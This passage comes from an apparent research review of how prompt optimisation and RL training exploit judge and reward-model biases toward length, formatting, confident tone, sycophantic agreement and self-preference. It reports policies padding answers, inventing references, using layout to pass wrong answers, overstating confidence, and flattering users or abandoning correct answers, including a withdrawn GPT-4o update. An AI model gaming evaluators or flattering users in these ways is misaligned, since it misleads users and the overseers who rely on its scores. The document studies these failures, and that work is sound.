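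Average scores rose by about 1.3 to 2.0 points on a 9-point scale, depending on the judge, and over 65% of the attempts raised the score. Length and formatting don't account for all of the increase, because some edits insert invented material, such as a made-up reference. Repeated attempts also raise scores by themselves, because the program keeps the highest-scoring version even if the judge scored it high by chance.

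A test on automated peer review suggests how much the repetition matters. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the full method raised the average score from 5.67 to 7.63. Choosing randomly among the same edits raised it to 7.31, and rewriting the text only for fluency and clarity in every round raised it to 6.84, more than half of the full method's gain.

Yang and colleagues also compared the score changes with 18 style features. Extra length and italics correlated with higher scores from all five judges, but other preferences conflicted. For example, Gemini and Qwen rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek penalized them. An answer optimized for one judge often did not score well with another.

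The five judges may agree on length partly because none of them was a Claude model or GPT-4o. In Soumik's test, GPT-4o was close to neutral on padding, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer. When the longer answer was more complete, every judge in that test chose it at least 88% of the time. A prompt that asks for more detail can therefore raise the score from any of these judges if the detail makes the answer more complete, but padding raises the score from only some of them.

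Subtracting the estimated effect of simple features such as length and headers barely changed the scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A similar correction had removed most of the gain GPT-4 Turbo got in AlpacaEval from being asked for detail. One likely reason for the difference is that asking for detail mainly changes length, while Yang and colleagues' search over eight kinds of edit can gather small gains from many features that the correction doesn't cover.

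### What training does with length

After Dubois and colleagues corrected the AlpacaEval rankings for length, the models that dropped furthest were open models trained with RLHF. They considered this consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's length bias, but a leaderboard can't show how the models came to write such long answers.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had already measured how much length contributes to the gains from training. They trained Llama-7B policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They then sorted the answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. Rewards would have risen within the bins if training had improved answers of a given length.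 If training had only made answers longer, more of them would have fallen into higher-scoring bins, but the rewards within each bin would have stayed the same.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, normal training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
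| Win rate, training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

*Win rates are against the untrained policy, with language models as judges. From Singhal and colleagues.*

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. The share that came from other improvements was largest on Stack, partly because answers there were already close to the length limit.

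Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target number of tokens. With the WebGPT target of 156, a 100-token answer scores 0.64 and a 156-token answer scores the maximum of 1. Policies trained on this formula did about as well against the untrained policy as those trained on the learned reward model.

The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this result, as the last row of the table shows. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Training on length must have changed something else that the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this change, since repetitive padding would move the policy far from its starting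 point, while adding description would lengthen answers with a smaller shift. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

In another WebGPT run, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens under normal training to 128. The outside judges were almost evenly split, with 49% preferring the shorter-answer policy, but the reward model scored the longer answers higher, at 0.25 against −0.05. This suggests that about a hundred tokens per answer were padding that earned reward without any visible benefit to the judges. On the other two datasets, the policy trained with rescaled rewards lost to the normal one.

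The bias came from the reward models, and it was stronger than their training data would suggest. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer was preferred only 55.7% of the time, but among eight answers to the same question, the reward model's score correlated with length at 0.72. In most of the examples that the reward models learned most confidently, the longer answer had won. Balancing the data by length had mixed results. On Stack, the policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the untrained policy's 203, and beat those from normal training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length hardly changed.

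Wang and colleagues report that policies exploit length across training methods. *RLAR* (2026) gives an example with a much stronger judge, GPT-5. Policies trained on GPT-5's judgments wrote answers 30% longer than policies that earned part of their reward from fixed rules. The two kinds of reward differ in more than their treatment of length, so the 30% does not isolate the effect of GPT-5's bias.

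*RLAR* also describes a formatting failure. Three Qwen3-8B policies, each trained on a different reward model, scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because of their layout rather than their arithmetic. GSM8K's instructions asked for the final answer after a particular marker, but the policies put every answer in a box, as another benchmark required. Training on any of the three reward models didn't prevent the policies from using one layout for everything and ignoring an explicit instruction.

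### One planted bias under selection and training

The training experiments described so far used whatever bias the evaluator already had. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) deliberately introduced one, then optimized against it with both best-of-n and training. They removed every answer containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained other reward models on the same data plus a few pairs of answers that were identical except that the preferred one had bold type or a list.

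Adding very few pairs was enough to bias the reward model. Without added pairs, it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data raised this to 71.5%, and 1.4% raised it to 79.5%. The preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88% with 0.7% extra data, which is at most about 500 pairs. The reward model for the main experiments was trained with both 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, and it preferred bold 83% of the time and lists 80%.

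For best-of-n, Zhang and colleagues sampled from Llama-3-8B-it, a fully trained chat model. They used offline direct preference optimization (DPO), iterative DPO, and PPO to train Llama-3-8B-SFT, a related model that had undergone less training. For both versions of DPO, they sampled five answers to each prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained the policy on the pairs. The offline version sampled all the answers from the starting model, while the iterative version divided the same 60,000 prompts into three rounds and sampled from the latest policy in each round.

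| Method | Bold, before → after | Odds multiplied by | Lists, before → after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 42.8% → 51.9% | 1.4 | 57.1% → 64.4% | 1.4 |
| Offline DPO | 0.37% → 4.2% | 12 | 27.0% → 44.8% | 2.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.37% → 26.9% | 99 | 27.0% → 55.6% | 3.4 |
| PPO | 0.37% → 22.7% | 79 | 27.0% → 46.9% | 2.4 |

*Share of answers with each pattern, from Zhang and colleagues; the odds are calculated from their percentages.*

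Every method moved both patterns in the direction of the bias. The sizes of the shifts are harder to compare, because the chat model already used bold type in 43% of its answers and the SFT model almost never did. Comparing odds partly accounts for these different starting points. Training increased the odds of both patterns more than selection did, and the difference was very large for bold type.

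Best-of-n would have needed many draws to match that difference from the same starting model. If 0.37% of answers contain bold type, sixteen draws include a bold answer at most 5.8% of the time, however highly the reward model scores it. Reaching iterative DPO's 26.9% would take at least 85 draws per question.

Fresh sampling seems to explain most of the gap between the two versions of DPO. The iterative policy was about as biased after one round and 20,000 prompts as the offline policy was after all 60,000. The rest came in later rounds, through the compounding described in the previous section.

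The planted pairs may not fully explain the rise. Zhang and colleagues also list a policy that a different group trained from the same starting model with iterative DPO, using a reward model trained on more preference data and no planted pairs. That policy used bold type in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce as much formatting as a deliberate attack.

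The policies did not clearly get worse, either. Iterative DPO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 10.2% to 33.1% and left mathematics and coding scores roughly unchanged. Formatting may account for part of that win rate. When two answers differed only in bold type, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain one in 1%, and called the rest ties. In one example, GPT-4 ranked answer B above answer A, but reversed the ranking when bold type was added to A. The training experiment demonstrates that training amplifies a formatting bias, but not that overoptimization occurred.

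Reducing one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had retrained it to remove several known biases, but not its formatting biases. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) claims more generally that correcting one bias redirects the optimization pressure.

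### A layout that made wrong answers pass

The clearest case of formatting overriding correctness was accidental. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, across four base models and four reward mixtures, meant to teach models to decline unanswerable questions without losing other abilities. For one of the rewards, GPT-4o compared the policy's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset with reference answers. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0. The judge's prompt was long, included worked examples, and was originally written to grade SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that none of the runs trained on.

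Nothing unusual happened in 15 of the 16 runs. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, the judge accepted about 5% of SimpleQA answers for about 400 steps, and then the share jumped to roughly 95%. The HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to 95% over the same period.

Su then examined answers to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training. The judge accepted 47 of them (31.3%), and Su does not explain why this is so far below the 95% on the training curve. Only 10 of the 150 answers (6.7%) contained the reference answer or its main words. (Su's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the accepted answers, but the table shows that it is a share of all of them.) Of the 47 accepted answers, 85% contained neither. Before training, the judge accepted 8 of the model's answers, and 12 contained the reference. The judge's acceptance rate therefore rose almost sixfold during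 training, while true quality, by this rough check, stayed the same or fell slightly.

The judge graded consistently, accepting between 32% and 34% of the same set of answers in each of five gradings. But the policy had changed its layout and now wrote longer answers with headings, bold type and bullet points, often with a section called "Key context" that it had made up. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had third-level headings, compared with 22% or less in every other run.

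To test whether layout alone could raise the judge's acceptance rate, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' answers without changing their content. On SimpleQA, the rate for the untrained Qwen3-4B rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. Exploiting the same bias at inference time therefore gained 12 to 15 points, compared with 26 from training. This comparison depends on the reformatters having left the content unchanged. Su doesn't report checking whether the reference answer appeared more often after reformatting, and GPT-5 may know some answers that Qwen3-4B does not.

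Reformatting the trained policy's answers did little or lowered the score in three of the four tests, and Su argues from this that the policy had already reached a local optimum. In the fourth test, reformatting by GPT-4o raised the policy's SimpleQA score from 31.3% to 41.3%, so the policy had not found the best layout for this judge.

Su later replaced the judge with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. The new judge runs without random sampling. The behaviour has not returned in later runs, but Su does not say how many there were. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the exploit appeared only once in 16 runs with the old judge. If the new judge were just as vulnerable, there would be about a 36% chance of seeing no exploit in 16 more runs, and it would take 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Several settings also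 changed at once, so even a real improvement could not be attributed to the shorter prompt alone.

This is one accidental case in a small model. The other three base models had the same training data and biased judge, but none learned the trick.

### How closely the two methods agree

Prompting and reinforcement learning both exploit a judge's preference for length and formatting. Asking for detail in the prompt raises the score from a judge that favors long answers, and reinforcement learning on a reward model with the same bias produces longer answers. Reformatting a wrong answer and training on the judge's verdicts both fooled the SimpleQA grader. None of these experiments compared prompt search and reinforcement learning on the same evaluator from the same starting policy, so they show only that the two methods exploit the same features.

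Both methods probably exploit this preference because length and formatting are easy features to find. Instructions such as "answer in detail" or "use headings and bullet points" are simple to write, and a model rewriting prompts will eventually propose them. Training needs examples of a feature to reward, and ordinary sampling produces them. Two sampled answers almost always differ in length, so a length bias can affect nearly every comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 27% of the starting answers contained lists. Only 0.37% contained bold type, but at that rate, sampling five answers to each of 20,000 prompts would still produce a bold answer for up to about 370 prompts. The first round of training could reward those answers, and later rounds had more bold answers to reward.

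The two methods differ more in the size of their effects than in the direction. A prompt takes full effect at once, to the extent that the policy can follow it, whereas the effect of training depends on the starting policy, the number of rounds and some luck. Training on length also improved WebGPT answers in a way that picking the longest of eight did not. If a request for detail or headings raises a judge's score without improving the answers, a developer has good reason to expect training to push answers in the same direction, but can't tell from the prompt how far.

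## How does each method exploit confident tone and sycophantic agreement?

Padding is useless in any answer, but a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is certainly right, and agreement is appropriate when the user is right. To reward either feature properly, an evaluator has to determine whether the answer is correct, and often it can't.

### Why hedging loses points

Suppose a judge cannot check the claims it reads, and that in ordinary answers 80% of confidently worded claims are right but only 50% of hedged ones are. The judge does best by scoring confident answers 0.8 and hedged ones 0.5. A policy that hedges half the time then averages a score of 0.65, which matches its accuracy. If the policy drops all its hedges without learning anything new, its accuracy stays at 65% but its score rises to 0.8. Wang and colleagues give authoritative tone as an example of an easily learned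 feature that policies amplify because it consistently won human approval.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests judges with a benchmark called EMBER. GPT-4o inserted phrases of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but") into existing answers, and people checked the edits. The phrases were the twenty most common of each kind in language models' writing. In one of EMBER's two tasks, the judge reads a right and a wrong answer to the same instruction, in both orders, and must pick the right one.

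| Judge | Both plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer asserted | Wrong answer asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

*How often each judge picked the right answer. In the last three columns, the other answer is plain. From the EMBER experiments.*

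Hedging the right answer made every judge less accurate, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell below 50%. Adding a phrase of certainty to the right answer also lowered accuracy, and adding one to the wrong answer made the judges reject it more often. The judges favored plain statements over assertive ones, and assertive ones over hedged ones. A policy scored by these judges would do better if it dropped "I'm not sure", but slightly worse if it then added "certainly".

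The other task gives the judge a reference answer and asks whether a single answer is correct. Although judges could compare the answer with the reference, most still penalized hedging. When GPT-4's correct answers contained a hedge, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama-3-8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, and its rate rose slightly from 86.5% to 88.5%. Nine people who graded a sample of 100 questions were almost unaffected, grading 87.3% of plain and assertive answers correctly and 87.0% of hedged ones.

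With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. If a policy hedges everything, a prompt telling it to stop could therefore raise its win rate with this judge by about 36 points, though a policy that rarely hedges would gain almost nothing. A prompt search would probably try this instruction because it is easy to write.

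These judges are now old. Zhou and colleagues found that the newer judges they tested were less sensitive to tone, but they edited both answers at once, so their test doesn't show which edit mattered.

### Training on stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied a more explicit signal, a confidence score from 0 to 10 that they asked models to put at the end of each answer. To test reward models, they took answers from a standard benchmark, attached a random high score (7 to 10) to one copy and a random low score (0 to 3) to another, and compared the rewards. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had the high score and a good answer the low one, the reward models preferred the bad answer much more often than without the scores.

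Leng and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on 20,480 prompts. One version used ordinary prompts. A second kept the same biased reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. A third used the same requests with a corrected reward model. They measured each policy's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

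| Llama3-8B, answering directly | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence requests | Requests and corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 41.1 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 47.0 |
| TruthfulQA, calibration error | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 71.8 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| CommonsenseQA, calibration error | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 12.2 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
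| GSM8K, calibration error | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |

*All figures in percent, from Leng and colleagues.*

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons, across six datasets and two ways of prompting. This doesn't support Leng and colleagues' description of ordinary PPO as making calibration worse. On Mistral-7B, with direct answers, it raised the error on five of the six datasets, but by less than two points each time. When the training prompts included requests for confidence, Llama3-8B's error rose above its starting value in nine of the twelve comparisons.

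The difference probably arose because the prompts in ordinary PPO didn't ask for a confidence score, so the reward model rarely had one to overvalue. Prompts that requested a score made the policy write one, which training could then push up.

Calibration error also hides part of the change in confidence, because it falls when accuracy rises. For a policy that is overconfident throughout, the error equals average stated confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to the error gives the average confidence. On TruthfulQA, this is about 87% before training, 89% after ordinary PPO and 99% after PPO with confidence requests. On GSM8K, the policy trained with confidence requests must have claimed complete confidence on practically every question while getting about one in ten right, which made its scores useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

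The corrected reward model learned from four copies of each pair of answers, with high and low confidence attached to both the better and the worse answer. Leng and colleagues trained it to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. Their other correction leaves the reward model alone. It scores the answer with the confidence statement removed, giving r, and then pays

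r + 2 × (r − average r) × (c − 0.5),

where c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, claiming 90% confidence adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below, the same claim costs 0.8 points. This makes confidence worthwhile only on better-than-average answers, although the reward model still decides which answers those are. Both corrections reduced calibration error while keeping accuracy roughly the same.

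An answer can include claims about its own quality, either as a confidence score or in ordinary sentences. If a judge uses a rubric with items for thoroughness and friendliness, a closing line such as "This covers every aspect of the problem" might raise the thoroughness score, and an opening such as "What an excellent question" might raise the friendliness score. A developer can check for this by deleting those sentences and grading the answer again. If the score falls, the judge was giving credit for them.

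### Three kinds of sycophancy

A sycophantic policy might agree with a user's false belief, flatter the user's work, or abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for all three behaviors.

In the test of false beliefs, the user added a remark such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. This weak hint reduced accuracy by up to 27%, affecting Llama 2 most and GPT-4 least. In a related test, called mimicry, the user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

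To test for flattery, Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first with no stated preference and then with "I really like" or "I really dislike" added. The assistants praised a text more when the user said they liked it and criticized it more when the user said they disliked it. Sharma and colleagues call this feedback sycophancy. To measure it, they find how often the comments are more positive than those given with no stated preference, then subtract the rate for disliked texts from the rate for liked ones.

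In a test of whether assistants back down when challenged, the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

Newer work suggests that agreement and giving way come from different stages of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the base model (trained only to predict text) through later training to the released version. It used multiple-choice questions, so it could measure the probability of each option directly instead of relying on a judge.

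They measure how firmly a model holds its answer separately from how far a suggestion moves it. Firmness is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested answer, B, 10%, so its firmness is log 8, or 2.08. After the user says "I think the answer is B", the probabilities become 50% and 40%, and firmness falls to 0.22. The suggestion moved the model by 1.86, but its answer stayed the same. The same shift would have put B ahead in a model that started at 60% and 30%, where firmness is only 0.69. Counting only changed answers would make the first model look resistant and the second sycophantic, although the suggestion moved both equally.

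By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim swayed it more than a claim from an unreliable source did. Later training changed the strength of this effect and made the models firmer. In conversation, however, base models mostly kept their answers after a bare objection, while every version with later training dropped its answers more often than its base model did, regardless of how firmly it had held them.

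Some of these versions had only had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They backed down more than their base models without any optimization against a reward. A released assistant's tendency to back down is therefore weak evidence that it learned to exploit a reward model. Showing that requires comparing the policy just before reinforcement learning with the policy after it.

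### Optimizing against a preference model

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in human preference data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people preferred. It predicted 71.3% of new pairs correctly, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

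No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but optimization can turn a small preference into a large change. Suppose a reward model learns that people choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time when everything else is equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives agreement a bonus of 0.24 points. If the policy initially agrees in 20% of its answers, the reweighting formula with β = 0.1 raises this to 74%.

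In practice, judges reward truth as well as agreement. Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model (their term for a reward model) used to train Claude 2, with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. As they optimized harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because sycophancy is only one of several features that preference models reward.

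The Claude 2 preference model sometimes ranked less truthful answers above more truthful ones. Sharma and colleagues built a second evaluator by giving the same model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n with this evaluator returned more truthful answers than best-of-n with the ordinary preference model, so the policy was able to write them.

These results don't show that best-of-n and reinforcement learning exploit agreement in the same way, and their effects differed in an experiment with another reward model. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested feedback on poems using Starling-RM, an open reward model, and Starling-LM, a policy trained on it. Starling-LM's comments were more positive than the neutral ones for 70% of the poems the user liked, but for only 7% of those the user disliked. Most of this 63-point gap existed before reinforcement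 learning, which raised feedback sycophancy only slightly. When best-of-n used Starling-RM to choose among answers from another policy, OpenChat-3.5, feedback sycophancy clearly fell as n grew.

This need not contradict the theory, which compares the two methods on the same question. Best-of-n applied Starling-RM directly to the poem questions, whereas reinforcement learning applied it to the training prompts and the policy carried what it had learned over to the poems. If training rewarded a warmer tone on other subjects, the policy might have become more flattering about poems even though Starling-RM preferred less flattering comments on them. The rise was also small enough that it could be due to chance. The Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain experiments, described later, compare the methods more closely because they use both on one flawed score.

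### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes a policy agree more often with a false belief. Let p be the share of the original policy's answers to a question that agree. For an ideal policy trained with a KL penalty, the change in that share is

p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z.

Here A is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, C is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement rises if A is larger than C and falls if A is smaller. If the original policy almost never endorses the mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify.

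With a strong KL penalty, whether training makes agreement more or less common depends on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the result. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. All the corrections score 1. Among the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and score 0, while 10% are charming and score 3, so agreement averages only 0.3. If the penalty's weight, β, is 2, the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 26%. It rises to 31% with β = 1 and to 71% with β = 0.5.

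Best-of-n shows a similar pattern. Choosing the better of two answers cuts agreement to 13%, because the reward model scores a correction above a clumsy agreement. With 16 draws, the sample often includes a charming agreement, which scores above a correction, and agreement rises to 39%. With 64 draws, it reaches 86%. A developer who tests best-of-4 on this question would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy, but a long training run on the same reward model could make the policy agree most of the time.

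The reward model's preference has to come from its training data, but Shapira and colleagues show that a simple majority among human raters does not determine it. In the Bradley–Terry model, the preference depends on the log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one, averaged across pairs, so a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the learned reward favours corrections on average.

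Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion or an "Are you sure?" challenge. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

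Shapira and colleagues then ran best-of-n with a policy that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As n grew, sycophancy rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured corrections. A version of the policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the original, so both selection and training can increase sycophancy. However, they report the PPO result for all the questions together, so it doesn't show whether training also reduced sycophancy where the reward model favoured corrections.

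Given the 30–40% figure, prompt search may be worse at exploiting this bias than best-of-n or reinforcement learning. An instruction to endorse whatever the user believes would raise the reward on a minority of questions and lower it on the rest. A search that compares average scores would probably reject it, unless the gains were much larger than the losses. The prompt would have to specify when to agree, whereas best-of-n chooses separately for each question and reinforcement learning can pick up the pattern from the rewards.

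Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreeing answers that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with β = 0.5, subtracting 0.86 points from the reward of every agreeing answer lowers their share from 71% back to 30%. The share goes no lower because the penalty cancels only what training added. Using the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the endorsement is implicit. Training could then exploit the detector, for example by rewarding answers that leave a false belief uncorrected without stating it.

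### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is the best-known case of sycophancy from training in a widely used product, but OpenAI's explanation of what caused it is an early assessment without published experiments that isolate each cause.

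OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the shift. OpenAI also says ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

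The case fits a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues made but did not test. They expect more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, as with thumbs ratings, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. A separate rater may not hold that belief.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, including those of behaviour. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the model.

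The A/B tests were particularly unlikely to catch the problem because they relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery in training, they will tend to reward it in the test too. Checking true quality requires other evidence, such as whether the assistant corrects a user who is wrong.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly mitigated much of the harm. A prompt could therefore suppress much of what training had produced. Even so, on Monday OpenAI began replacing the model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

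### When users want warmth or confidence

A higher score for warmth reflects a real gain rather than an exploit if users want warmth and it does not distort the answer. Many people like a friendly assistant that gives clear answers, and a beginner who shares a first poem may write a second if the comments are encouraging. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects, and no single default personality can suit everyone.

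Warmth becomes an exploit when it replaces information that the user needs. The feedback test can show this by comparing an assistant's comments on the same poem with and without the user saying "I really like this poem." The assistant may describe a weak ending more gently if the user likes the poem, but it should still identify the weakness. If it drops the criticism, any extra reward from the evaluator is for withholding that information.

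A policy deserves credit for sounding certain when it is right and doubtful when it may be wrong, because that wording tells users how likely an answer is to be right. Leng and colleagues' policy, which stated full confidence on nearly every mathematics problem, earned credit for certainty it had no basis for. Hedging can be an exploit too. If a judge rewards modesty, a policy could add "I may be wrong" to every answer, and users would again be unable to tell which answers to check.

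A model is right to change its answer when the user gives a reason. "Are you sure?" is not a reason, so the model might recheck its work but should not drop a correct answer because of the question alone. A user who names another answer provides slightly better evidence, especially if they know the subject, and this should matter most when the model was unsure to begin with. Yao and colleagues found that when the user named an alternative, most models with later training gave up their firmly held answers almost as readily as their loosely held ones. They interpret this as compliance with the user rather than a response to evidence.

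Users' approval can also be the goal itself. In an application meant only to entertain, a flattering answer that people enjoy may be a good one, but the same flattery could be dangerous in advice about medication. Approval ratings will look good in both cases after optimization, so the developer has to decide beforehand what counts as quality.

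## Can either method exploit a judge's preference for text like its own?

A judge that keeps choosing its own answers may recognize them as its own, or it may favour any text it finds predictable. Its answers may also be better, in which case its choices are not self-preference.

Whether an optimizer can exploit a judge's preference for text like its own depends on the reason for that preference. If the judge favours text it finds predictable, any policy can raise its score by wording its answers more as the judge would. If the judge favours text it recognises as its own, the policy must imitate the judge well enough for the judge to mistake the text for its own. If the judge favours its own answers because they are better, a policy that imitates them earns a higher score by improving, not by exploiting a bias.

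### How much remains after allowing for quality

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. The difference between these rates, 0.52, is the paper's measure of self-preference, and GPT-4's was the largest of the eight.

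This measure can be large even when the judge is unbiased, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. If each human vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, two people will agree 82% of the time, which is close to the actual rate. Under that assumption, GPT-4's answer was better in 97% of the pairs, and most votes for the other answer were mistakes. A judge that was always right would then score 0.78 on this measure, well above GPT-4.

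A better design keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical answers, does this by comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with its average rank from outside judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No model judged its own answers, so any preference was for text from another model in the same family.

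The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% support (the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half), while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, which suggests a bias of 7.6 points toward its own family. The Qwen judge gave other families' answers only 46% on average, but that 16-point gap overstates the bias because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall. Comparing support across families in this way also made the Yi judge look unbiased, although it favoured its own family by 7.6 points relative to the other judges. Measured against the other judges, the average bias across the four families was 6.7 points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not shrink the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

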